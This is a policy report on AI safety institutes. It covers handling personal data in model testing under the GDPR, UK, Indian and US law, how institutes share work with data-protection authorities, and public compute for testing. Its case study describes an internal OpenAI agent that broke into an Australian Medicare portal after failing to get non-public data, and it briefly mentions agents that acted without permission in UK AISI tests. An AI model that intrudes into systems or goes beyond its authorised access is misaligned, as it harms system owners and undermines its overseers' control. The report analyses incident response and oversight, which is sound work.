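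## Handling personal data lawfully when testing models

An institute that gets access to a model may also receive personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, about people who have never heard of it. Language models learn from text that contains names, addresses and opinions, and they can repeat some of it when a tester prompts them. A test transcript that includes a stranger's phone number therefore contains personal data.

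An institute is likely to meet personal data in four places:

- prompts that testers write about real people;
- training data that a model repeats;
- logs of users' conversations, supplied by a developer;
- records about volunteers in experiments.

Prompts are the easiest to deal with, since testers can often invent the people in them. But testers cannot control the answers, and a question about an invented doctor may produce an answer about a real one. Chat logs are harder to deal with because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Deleting the account name does little to hide who the user is if the conversation mentions their employer and village.

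The UK AISI has run large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in the journal *Science*. Volunteers in such experiments know that they are taking part, but the experiments may record their political opinions. EU law protects this information more strictly than ordinary personal data, as it does information about health, religion and some other subjects.

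### The steps under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It covers national institutes, while the European AI Office follows a separate regulation for EU bodies, which has very similar rules. National security work can fall outside the GDPR, but an institute is not exempt just because it has "security" in its name.

The institute first has to establish who the data controller is, meaning the body that decides why and how to use the data and is legally responsible for it. If the institute is not a separate legal entity, the controller is usually its host. In a July 2024 notice for job applicants, AISI (2024) named its department, DSIT, as the controller. That role has presumably passed to the Cabinet Office, which took over the institute in 2026.

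A contractor that only follows the controller's instructions is a processor and needs a written contract. In DSIT's *AI cyber security training project* (2026), for example, the department is the controller for some online workshops and a consultancy is the processor. A model's developer is harder to classify. If it keeps the institute's prompts and uses them to improve its product, it is probably a controller for that copy.

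The controller then needs one of the GDPR's six lawful bases. Companies often rely on their legitimate interests, but public authorities cannot use that basis for their official tasks. Most institutes will instead rely on a task in the public interest. EU or national law must provide for that task, according to the consultation version of *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. An institute that ministers created without a statute should therefore check that its host's legal tasks cover model testing. Sensitive data need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a law that permits the research.

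Research ethics normally requires volunteers to agree to take part in an experiment, but the EDPB treats this as separate from consent to the use of their data. An institute can therefore ask volunteers to agree to the experiment and rely on its public task as the legal basis for using their data. If it relies on consent instead, it must stop using the data of anyone who withdraws that consent, unless another legal basis applies. If it does not yet know which studies it will run, it can ask for consent to a whole field of research, but must then keep volunteers informed and add other safeguards.

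The GDPR also relaxes some rules for scientific research. An institute still needs a lawful basis, but it can reuse data collected for another purpose, keep the data longer, and refuse a request to erase them if erasure would seriously impair the research. The EDPB factsheet *Scientific research* (2026) stresses that this flexibility depends on safeguards.

Six factors help to show that a project is genuinely scientific:

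- a methodical approach;
- ethical standards;
- results that others can check;
- independent and qualified researchers;
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing;
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways.

A project that meets all six of the EDPB's factors counts as research unless someone shows otherwise. One of the EDPB's examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. Independence is the most difficult factor for a government institute, because researchers should be free to choose their methods and publish their results. If a minister can block a paper, the institute has a weaker claim to be doing research. An institute that runs the same test on every new model for a regulator may be doing inspection rather than research.

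In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes amendments in the European Parliament that would expressly include testing AI systems in the definition, and others that would exclude developing, training or optimising them. Under the second group of amendments, an institute that only queries finished models might still qualify, but one that retrains a model to see whether its safeguards survive might not.

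The controller must write an impact assessment before starting any work likely to put people at high risk. The assessment sets out how the work could harm people and how the controller will prevent that harm. Tests that try to extract private facts will often need one. If the risk stays high despite the precautions, the controller must consult the data-protection authority before going ahead.

How an institute secures personal data, and how long it keeps them, depend on how much it needs to know. Researchers should use anonymous data if they can, or else pseudonymised data, which have codes in place of names. Pseudonymised data are still personal for anyone who can match the codes to people. Each dataset needs a deletion date. If data leak, the controller must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

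Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area requires either a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately or a safeguard such as a standard contract. Two public authorities can also sign a binding agreement, which may suit institutes better. In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board approved the first European data protection seal for use in transfers (EDPB, 2026).

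Published results should normally leave out anything that directly identifies a person. The EDPB allows exceptions, such as political research on public figures or people who have agreed to publication.

### What institutes tell the public

People have a right to know who holds their data. When an institute gets personal data from someone other than the people it concerns, it can skip individual notices if they would take disproportionate effort, but it should then publish the information those notices would have contained.

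Published privacy notices offer little help to people whose data appear in a model test. AISI's May 2024 website policy (AISI, 2024) covers only visitors to the site and refers questions to DSIT's data protection officer. AISI's later *Privacy Policy* (2024) also covers email addresses and feedback from people who contact the institute. Singapore AISI's *Privacy Statement* covers data that people have supplied to the institute or to other government agencies.

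The British institute may well have good internal rules for test data, but someone whose address appeared in a transcript could not learn from its website notices how long the institute keeps it. A short public notice on model testing would fix this. It should name the controller and lawful basis, describe the personal data likely to be involved, and give the retention period and a contact address.

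### When a model itself counts as personal data

A model's weights are only numbers, so a developer might argue that they are not about anyone. The Irish data-protection authority asked the Board about this, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

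- someone could extract that person's data from the model itself;
- someone could get the data from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident.

Authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They have to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it. They look at how the developer selected and filtered the training data, whether it limited memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. Some models can never qualify as anonymous, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

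The EDPB accepts that a model open only to a company's employees may need less testing than a public one. An institute can less easily rely on this, even if it keeps the weights on a locked machine, because it employs people whose job is to get hidden information out of models. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, also warns against relying on a lack of motive and does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. An institute therefore cannot make weights anonymous just by promising the developer not to look for personal data. It should treat them as personal data unless there is good evidence that they are anonymous.

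The institute then needs a lawful basis for keeping its copy of the model, proper security and a deletion date. It should also make reasonable checks on whether the developer trained the model lawfully, such as asking where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. Unlawful training does not automatically stop the institute from testing the model, but authorities will take it into account. They can order a developer to erase a dataset or even the whole model, so an access agreement should require the developer to report any such order. An institute that uses only the developer's interface avoids most of these duties but must still protect any personal data in its prompts and the answers.

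A later court ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, made the test depend more on who holds the data. Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC, dates the ruling to 4 September 2025 in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). As the EDPB applies it, the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. However, a processor has to judge the data from the controller's position, so a cloud company that stores weights on an institute's behalf cannot call them anonymous if they are personal data for the institute.

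The ruling also affects user logs. When a developer collects users' data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify anyone. An institute should ask to see that notice before it accepts any logs.

The Digital Omnibus could still change the law. Member state governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. They would add standards for pseudonymisation, which a note from the Council presidency places in a new Article 29a. Governments must still negotiate with the Parliament, so for now institutes should plan around the existing definition and Opinion 28/2024.

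### How the UK, India and the United States differ

| Step | United Kingdom | India | United States (federal institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Public task, including the functions of a government department | Consent or a listed use, such as a state function under law | No general list of bases; the agency needs legal authority for its work |
| Research | Anything that can reasonably be described as scientific | Exempt if it leads to no decision about a particular person and meets set standards | Federal rules protect human volunteers, often through ethics review |
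| Impact assessment | Required for high-risk work | Required only of organisations that the government designates as significant | Required for many electronic systems with information about the public |
| Transfer abroad | Protection must not be materially lower than in the UK | Allowed unless the government restricts it | No general rule, but limits on disclosing some agency records |

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. All the act's data-protection provisions are now in force, according to *Information security and integrity* from the ICO, the British regulator. Because a government department's functions count as a public task, the UK AISI can use public task as its lawful basis for processing personal data without a founding statute. The act also makes it easier for developers to share logs. If a public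 body requests data it needs for a task such as protecting public security, the developer no longer has to weigh its own interests against those of its users.

In November 2025, India's government published rules to implement the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, with a timetable under which most duties start in May 2027. An institute should follow them now, because it may still hold data it collects today when they take effect. The act does not cover data that people have made public themselves, so it would not protect an address that someone posted on their own website, but it would protect one that a data broker published without asking.

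The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies handle records about citizens and permanent residents, but it covers only records that an agency retrieves by name or another personal identifier. The act probably would not cover test transcripts that CAISI files by run number, but it would cover a list of volunteers that staff search by name. State privacy laws mainly regulate companies. An American institute therefore has more freedom in handling personal data than a European one, and outsiders depend more on the rules it sets for itself.

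### Example: does a chatbot reveal home addresses?

Suppose an institute in an EU country wants to find out how often a chatbot gives out people's home addresses. The institute is part of a ministry and tests the chatbot through the developer's interface. The figures below are invented.

1. **People.** The institute recruits 200 adult volunteers whose addresses appear somewhere online, and makes up another 200 people. The made-up people show how often the chatbot simply invents an address. The most likely error is to test celebrities or colleagues because their names are handy. Celebrities attract stalkers, and colleagues may not feel free to refuse.

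2. **Controller.** The ministry is the controller, and a contractor that runs the prompts is its processor. It is easy to forget the chatbot's developer, which receives every prompt. The institute gets a written promise that the developer will not train on the prompts and will delete them after the test.

3. **Lawful basis.** The institute relies on its public task and separately asks volunteers to agree to take part. The likely error is to treat their signatures as covering everyone. Volunteers live with partners and flatmates, and the chatbot may also reveal the addresses of strangers, none of whom have agreed to anything.

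4. **Research exemption.** The team writes a research plan, gets an ethics review and commits to publishing the result, whatever it is. A careless team would assume that everything a research institute does is research.

5. **Impact assessment.** The worst outcome is that a leaked transcript leads a violent former partner to someone's door. The institute excludes volunteers who know they are at risk, and programs the test to stop if the chatbot starts listing strangers' addresses. Teams often leave the assessment until after a small pilot, but the pilot already uses real people's data.

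6. **Security.** Each prompt contains a volunteer's name and town. A program on the institute's own computer compares the answer with the real address and records whether they match. The error to avoid is asking the chatbot whether someone lives at a particular address, because that gives the address to the developer. A match counts even if the chatbot worked out the address from clues. The EDPB gives the similar example of location data that show where an app's user spends each night.

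7. **Retention.** A second researcher checks a sample of the answers, and the institute deletes all addresses within 90 days. It keeps only the scores. A tempting shortcut is to replace each address with a hash, a code that a computer calculates from the text, and call the data anonymous. Anyone with a list of the country's addresses could calculate all the codes and look for matches.

8. **Transfer abroad.** The developer's servers are in the United States, so the first prompt is already a transfer and needs a legal basis. Many teams would think about transfers only when a foreign institute asked for the results. The EU's 2023 data arrangement with the United States covers only companies that have signed up, so it would not cover sending transcripts to CAISSI. The institute can send the totals instead.

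9. **Publication.** The chatbot gave the right address for 12 of the 200 volunteers, or 6%. It also gave an address for 50 of the 200 made-up people, or 25%. The institute publishes both figures, because an invented address can still send an angry stranger to somebody's house. With so few volunteers, the true rate for similar people could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. It is probably lower for the general public, since the institute chose people whose addresses were already online. The developer gets time to fix the problem before the institute publishes any prompts that work. The likeliest error is a screenshot in the report with the name blacked out and the street still visible.

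## Dividing work between the safety institute and the data-protection authority

An institute that finds a chatbot giving out people's home addresses may also have found a breach of data-protection law. It can tell the developer and publish the result, but it usually has no power to order a fix. A data-protection authority can order one, and under the GDPR it can also demand documents, inspect premises, ban a particular use of personal data and fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But many authorities employ few people who could have run the institute's test.

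The authority also supervises the institute's own handling of personal data. If the agents that acted without permission in the UK AISI's tests in July 2026 had copied customer records from a real company, Britain's authority, the ICO, might have had to investigate the institute while relying on it for technical help in other cases. An agreement between two such bodies should leave the authority free to investigate the institute and still use its help.

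### Four ways to arrange the work

| Arrangement | Where | Legal basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies that cooperate by agreement | United Kingdom, France | Data-protection law, with memoranda or joint projects | Either side can stop cooperating |
| Data-protection authority with AI duties | EU countries, especially the Netherlands; proposed in Brazil | EU AI Act; Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | The duties mostly concern uses of AI, not frontier models |
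| One regulator behind both functions | Singapore | Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | The same regulator promotes the industry |
| A general AI framework that coordinates both | South Korea, India | South Korea's AI Basic Act; India's 2025 guidelines, which are not law | Coordination depends on a committee |

The ICO works with other British public bodies through memoranda. In one of them, HM Government and the ICO promise each other a "no surprises approach" to data protection in government. The ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is closer to a safety institute's work. It covers cooperation on AI where the two bodies' remits meet, and they announced it in January 2024, according to Burges Salmon's *MoU between ICO and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*. Memoranda are quick to write, but officials have to maintain them when departments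 change, and the government has since broken up DSIT, the department the centre belonged to.

France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, is not one of the four members of the national institute, INESIA. But in 2025 it started a project called PANAME with two of them, ANSSI and PEReN, and with researchers led by a third, Inria. The partners are building software that checks whether a model leaks personal data it was trained on. The CNIL gets a test it can use in investigations, and the engineers learn what the law counts as a leak.

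The EU's AI Act gives some duties directly to data-protection authorities. For high-risk systems used in policing, border control, the courts and elections, Article 74 requires member states to choose either the data-protection authority or an equally independent body as supervisor. Article 77, in the text adopted in 2024, lets authorities that protect fundamental rights see the documents that the act requires for high-risk systems. If the documents are not enough, these authorities can ask the supervisor to organise a technical test, so they do not need to employ testers themselves.

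The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has had a department that coordinates the supervision of algorithms across Dutch regulators since 2023, before the act existed. In November 2024 the AP and the country's digital infrastructure inspectorate recommended that the AP supervise most high-risk uses outside regulated products, alongside the sector regulators. Dutch law has to settle the final division. Because the Netherlands has no AI safety institute, its arrangement is a better guide to supervising high-risk uses such as recruitment software than to testing frontier models.

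Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would make the data-protection authority (ANPD) the coordinator of a national system of AI supervision. Sector regulators would supervise AI in their own fields, and the ANPD would cover the rest. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, whose approval it also needed. The ANPD already has considerable power over AI under data-protection law. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and lifted the order about two months later after Meta agreed to changes.

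Section 5 of Singapore's data-protection act makes the Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA) the country's Personal Data Protection Commission. IMDA also helps fund the university centre that serves as the safety institute. It can therefore keep its privacy guidance consistent with its advice on testing. But IMDA is also responsible for developing the digital industry, and outsiders may not see how it settles conflicts between growth and privacy.

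South Korea's AI Basic Act sets up a national AI committee under the president, while the Personal Information Protection Commission keeps its own powers. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025 after the commission raised concerns. India's guidelines of November 2025 propose a coordinating group of ministries and regulators, with the safety institute as a technical adviser. The group would have little data-protection enforcement to coordinate at first, because most duties under India's data-protection act have not yet taken effect.

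Most countries already have a data-protection authority, so keeping it separate from the safety institute is usually the least disruptive choice. The government should also adopt a provision like Article 77, so that the authority has a right to request a test rather than relying on goodwill.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

A 2026 incident in Australia shows what happens when nobody has settled who should be told about a breach. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text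 messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 84 |
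| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the prime minister's office have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government orders a review | 97 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations | 144 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. At least 29 days later, it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The company wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that nobody believed at that stage that personal information had been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

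The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review. The government at first released only the recommendations, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The full text of PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and also criticises the government's handling of the incident. Agencies had good procedures for dealing with malicious hackers, but nobody was sure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

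### Which body had which duty

No Australian law specifically required an AI developer to report a misbehaving model. Services Australia had a narrow reporting duty under the Privacy Act, which requires an organisation to notify the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's data-protection authority, when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. This duty did not apply if the agent reached no personal information, so a government that relied on privacy law to learn about AI incidents could have missed this one.

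The Australian AI Safety Institute had no legal right to be told about the breach either. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), published 25 days before the breach, described the institute as "currently being established". The National Cyber Security Coordinator had an obvious role in the government's response, but learned of the breach no sooner than the institute did.

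The breach might have reached the OAIC late even if the agent had taken patient records. Services Australia took 50 days or more to notify the OAIC of 117 of the 165 breaches it reported between 2018–19 and 2024–25, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The security firm Adaca found that public bodies across government took 108 days on average to notify the OAIC, compared with three days for companies in 11 other industries, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026). OpenAI's month of silence was much longer than the companies' average but shorter than the government's. A new reporting duty will therefore do little unless it has a deadline and someone checks that organisations meet it.

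The OAIC and a safety institute could work together to verify OpenAI's statement about personal data. The OAIC has the legal expertise to decide what counts as personal information, but the best evidence would be the agent's logs, which OpenAI held. A safety institute should have staff who can read such logs and recognise what the agent was trying to do. If the OAIC used its own powers to obtain the logs, these staff could help interpret them.

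### What changed afterwards

In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) treated established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks and the new institute as one of the additions to them. Seven months later the government announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. These companies would have to notify the government quickly of incidents, keep security controls in place throughout development, and allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

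The safety institute would assess models and the new regulator would impose penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This would separate testing from enforcement, although companies will know that a bad test result could lead to a fine. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do the testing. The funding announced for the institute so far does not show where they would come from.

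By the end of September, the government had also ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures against rogue agents, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

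The OAIC's place in the new system is less clear. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review list the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia as partners, but not the OAIC. Leaving it out was defensible because the breach involved no personal data. A future breach may involve such data, so the 2027 legislation should specify when the new regulator must bring in the OAIC.

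### Who should lead on a shared incident

The agency with the most urgent job should lead. While a system is still open to attack, the cybersecurity agency should be in charge. If personal data have leaked, the data-protection authority should decide who must be told and how soon. The safety institute should find out why the model acted as it did and whether other models might do the same. This investigation will usually take longest, and repairs should not wait for it.

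The three bodies can carry out these roles only if they all hear about the incident. A single reporting point, staffed at all hours, could forward each report to them within a day. With such a system, OpenAI would not have had to guess which inbox to use, and the institute would not have had to wait for Services Australia to finish its checks. The EU's AI Act has a limited rule of this kind. When a supervisor of high-risk systems receives a report of a serious incident that infringes fundamental rights, it must inform the authorities that protect those rights.

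Rebecca Robertson of the legal technology firm Quillio proposes that AI companies notify affected users or their lawyers directly, so that people can act sooner. This would be a useful addition when a company can identify the victims. It would not have helped with the Medicare portal, where there may have been no individual victims. It also leaves the company to judge alone whether anyone was affected.

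### What the bodies may share, and whether it can lead to a fine

The September 2023 agreement between the ICO and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described in Hunton Andrews Kurth's *ICO and NCSC Sign Joint Memorandum of Understanding for Information Sharing*, gives Britain a usable model. Like a safety institute, the NCSC depends on companies telling it things voluntarily. The ICO gives the NCSC anonymised, aggregated information about cyber incidents, and shares details of a specific incident only when it is nationally significant, according to Edgar's *NCSC and ICO Sign Agreement to Partner on Cyber Threat Intelligence*. The NCSC seeks an organisation's consent before passing the ICO anything that organisation told it in confidence.

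Under Australia's statutory "Limited Use" rules, when a company tells the Australian Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a cyber incident, regulators generally cannot use that disclosure against it in civil enforcement. Regulators can still use their own powers to demand the same facts from the company. The PM&C review recommends exploring similar protection for developers who report AI incidents and near misses, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports.

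The Australian approach is a better compromise than the much broader ban on regulatory use in the American H.R. 9363, because it protects the act of reporting without making the underlying conduct immune. A data-protection authority might still learn from an institute's warning where to look, so the law should specify whether the authority can open an investigation based on a warning alone.

An agreement between an institute and an authority could sort information by where it came from:

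- **Test methods and general findings:** share them freely, since they identify no company.
- **Tests of a released model:** share them and allow their use in enforcement, because the authority could have run the same test itself.
- **Tests of an unreleased model:** hold them until the developer has had time to fix the problem, unless people are in immediate danger.
- **Documents a developer supplied voluntarily:** apply limited-use protection, with an exception for serious crime.
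- **Transcripts containing personal data:** remove the personal data first, unless the authority needs them for a particular case.

The protection should also depend on how quickly a company reports. The Australian review suggests considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The threat of prosecution gives a company a strong reason to stay silent, which is an argument for protecting reports. But a company that waits months should not get the same protection as one that reports within days. OpenAI's email of 10 September would have come far too late to qualify under a 72-hour limit.

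### How to avoid contradictory guidance

A safety institute may advise developers to keep detailed logs for a long time so that investigators can trace misuse. A data-protection authority may tell the same developers to delete users' conversations as soon as possible. Both requests are reasonable, but a developer that receives only one could follow it in good faith and still get into trouble with the other body.

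The two bodies should exchange drafts before publishing anything that affects both fields. They should also issue joint guidance on the few subjects where they often conflict, such as logs, tests that try to extract personal data, and access for outside researchers. For logs, they might agree on a short retention period for complete conversations and a longer one for records of suspected attacks. Where they cannot agree, the authority's reading of data-protection law should prevail, because an institute's guidance is usually voluntary. The authority should rely on the institute for technical facts, such as whether a method of removing names from a dataset works.

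In 2024 the ICO and Britain's competition, communications and financial regulators opened a joint advice service to which a company could send one question about several areas of law. A safety institute could join such a service as a technical adviser without becoming a regulator.

### Are privacy regulators the natural supervisors of AI?

In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board argued that data-protection authorities should supervise most of the AI Act's high-risk systems that affect people's rights, because they already had experience with AI, powers of investigation and legal guarantees of independence. Italy's authority had also acted early, ordering OpenAI in March 2023 to stop using Italians' data. ChatGPT went offline there for about a month. Britain launched its safety institute, and the United States announced its own, only that November.

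The most persuasive part of this case is the data-protection authority's independence. EU law forbids ministers from instructing a data-protection authority, while most safety institutes belong to a ministry or depend on one. Trouble like that over CAISSI's reporting line would be much less likely to arise in a European data-protection authority.

A data-protection authority's powers generally cover only personal data. A model that helps someone design a pathogen may reveal nothing about any living person. The Medicare breach apparently involved no personal data either, yet it led the government to propose a new regulator. A privacy regulator could gain the missing expertise by hiring biologists and security engineers, but it would still need a new law to use that expertise on such cases. The added work would also take staff away from a growing caseload. Australian businesses and government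 bodies reported 1,113 data breaches in 2024, up from 893 the year before, according to the national audit office (ANAO).

Some privacy regulators seek only part of the work of overseeing AI. In October 2026, Canada's privacy commissioners asked governments to consult them on laws about AI in health care and offered to coordinate enforcement among themselves. OIPC BC's *Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds* (2026) lists principles including safety and reliability as well as privacy, but it records no request to test frontier models.

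Privacy regulators are therefore well suited to supervising AI that makes decisions about people or uses their data, such as recruitment software and face recognition, but poorly suited to judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Germany made roughly this distinction when it gave the coordinating role under the AI Act to the Bundesnetzagentur, although its data-protection authorities had asked for a larger role. A country too small to afford two technical teams could let its data-protection authority borrow the institute's testers, as long as those testers do not investigate their own institute.

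## Giving the institute and outside researchers public computing power

Testers also need computing power to run models. Governments can provide public compute for the institute's own tests and for safety research by universities and small firms that the institute has no time to do. The institute's tests sometimes have to be run within days and on models that nobody else may see, so it needs a guaranteed share of a secure machine at short notice. Outside researchers mostly need cheap computing hours and a simple application form.

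### What GPUs can and cannot test

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and programmes usually allocate computing power in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour.

GPUs are most useful for work on open-weight models. An institute can run these models as often as it likes without showing the developer its prompts, and can retrain them or study their inner workings. Some safety research doesn't need a leading model. For example, researchers can train a small model with a deliberate flaw and check whether a detection method finds it.

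A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so testers cannot run it on a public supercomputer unless the developer shares the weights. Otherwise, they have to send prompts to the developer's system, paying by the token (a piece of a word) or using prepaid credits. An institute with GPUs but no access to closed models could test only open models, which would always be some months behind, judging by the AI Security Institute's comparison of hacking skills.

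### What a test costs

In a hypothetical test, an institute gives an open-weight model 500 tasks, with 10 attempts at each and 200,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 1 billion tokens. If each GPU processes 1,000 tokens a second, the test takes 1 million GPU-seconds, or about 278 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, it costs about $830.

A retraining experiment that uses 64 GPUs for 72 hours takes 4,608 GPU-hours and costs about $13,800, nearly 17 times as much. But the test's cost depends heavily on the assumptions.

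| Case | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Test as described | 278 | $830 |
| Each GPU processes only 100 tokens a second | 2,778 | $8,300 |
| Each attempt takes 2 million tokens | 2,778 | $8,300 |
| Both of these changes | 27,778 | $83,000 |
| Both, and the GPUs sit idle half the time | 55,556 | $167,000 |
| One retraining experiment | 4,608 | $13,800 |
| Ten retraining experiments | 46,080 | $138,000 |

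The slower speed is realistic for a very large model, which has to be spread across several GPUs. Long attempts are typical of AI agents, which may work on one task for hours. Testers also make mistakes and have to repeat runs, so a sensible budget would allow for at least twice the calculated hours.

Even so, an institute that ran the $83,000 version on 30 models would spend about $2.5 million, or 3% of the UK AISI's baseline budget of about $80 million a year. A well-funded institute can afford this, but it would take a quarter of the American center's budget of $10 million a year.

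Closed models cost more to test. If a developer charged $10 per million tokens, the original test would cost $10,000 instead of $830, and the version with long attempts would cost $100,000. Testing agents adds to the cost because they reprocess much of their earlier work at every step, and the developer may charge for those tokens too. An institute therefore needs a budget for tokens as well as a share of a supercomputer.

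### Who gets public compute, and on what terms

| Programme | Size | Price to users | Who qualifies | Share reserved for safety | Safety or privacy conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Research Resource | 5,448 GPUs in Bristol and 1,024 in Cambridge, with more planned | Free to academics; firms must pay part of their project's costs | UK researchers, firms, charities and public bodies | None in the open routes; the UK AISI has priority access | Users answer for personal data; no work above the lowest security classification |
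| Canada: Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | Up to C$2 billion | Smaller firms recover half to two-thirds of cloud costs | Firms with fewer than 500 staff; academics through separate systems | None announced | General privacy law; no special safety condition established |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 GPUs | About 65 rupees per GPU-hour | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | None announced | General privacy law; no special safety condition established |
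| EU: AI factories | 19 sites | Free for small firms' innovation projects | Start-ups and small firms; researchers through separate calls | None announced | GDPR |
| US: National AI Research Resource | Pilot that pools capacity from agencies and companies | Free | US researchers and educators; small firms with federal grants | No fixed share | Separate track for sensitive data |

The Canadian figures come from the 2024 federal budget and the compute strategy that followed it. The Indian and EU figures come from official announcements in 2025, so both programmes may have grown since.

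### The British system

The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes the two original machines of the AI Research Resource (AIRR): Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. Running continuously, Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year. The 278-GPU-hour test would take the whole machine about three minutes.

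The UK government wants to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, as part of up to £2 billion of investment described in its *UK Compute Roadmap*. Such announcements can be confusing because they use different starting points. For instance, DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026) promised a sixfold increase in supercomputing capacity. Researchers planning experiments would find a figure in GPU-hours more useful.

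Two routes, Rapid Access and Gateway, have no closing date. Rapid Access offers small and medium-sized organisations up to 20,000 GPU-hours to develop products before launch. Through Gateway, UKRI, the national research funder, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and a machine called Zenith, mainly to newcomers and people testing their code. Firms of any size, charities, universities and NHS bodies can apply to Gateway, according to UKRI's *AIRR Gateway route*. A Gateway award would cover only two of the retraining experiments described above.

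Larger projects have to wait for a special call. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. That is about a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and officials used a partial lottery to choose among those that scored well.

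The compute was free, but firms had to contribute to their projects. For a small firm's industrial research project, compute could cover at most 70% of eligible costs. If those costs were £100,000, the firm could receive up to £70,000 of compute and had to cover the other £30,000 itself. The limit fell to 45% for work closer to a finished product. A two-person safety start-up might still struggle to cover its share.

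The call's priority areas were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology, and did not include safety. Researchers could probably submit a safety project under scientific discovery, since that area includes new algorithms and software tools. But assessors scored proposals partly on their fit with the priorities, and an assessor who works on fusion may not recognise a good safety experiment.

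The institute does not have to compete for hours in this way. In 2023 the UK government promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute, priority access to Isambard-AI and Dawn. AIRR users also accept that officials may pause their work for high-priority projects or urgent national needs. Pausing other work is a reasonable way to give an institute computing power quickly, but officials should publish how often they do it, because the paused projects may include outside safety research.

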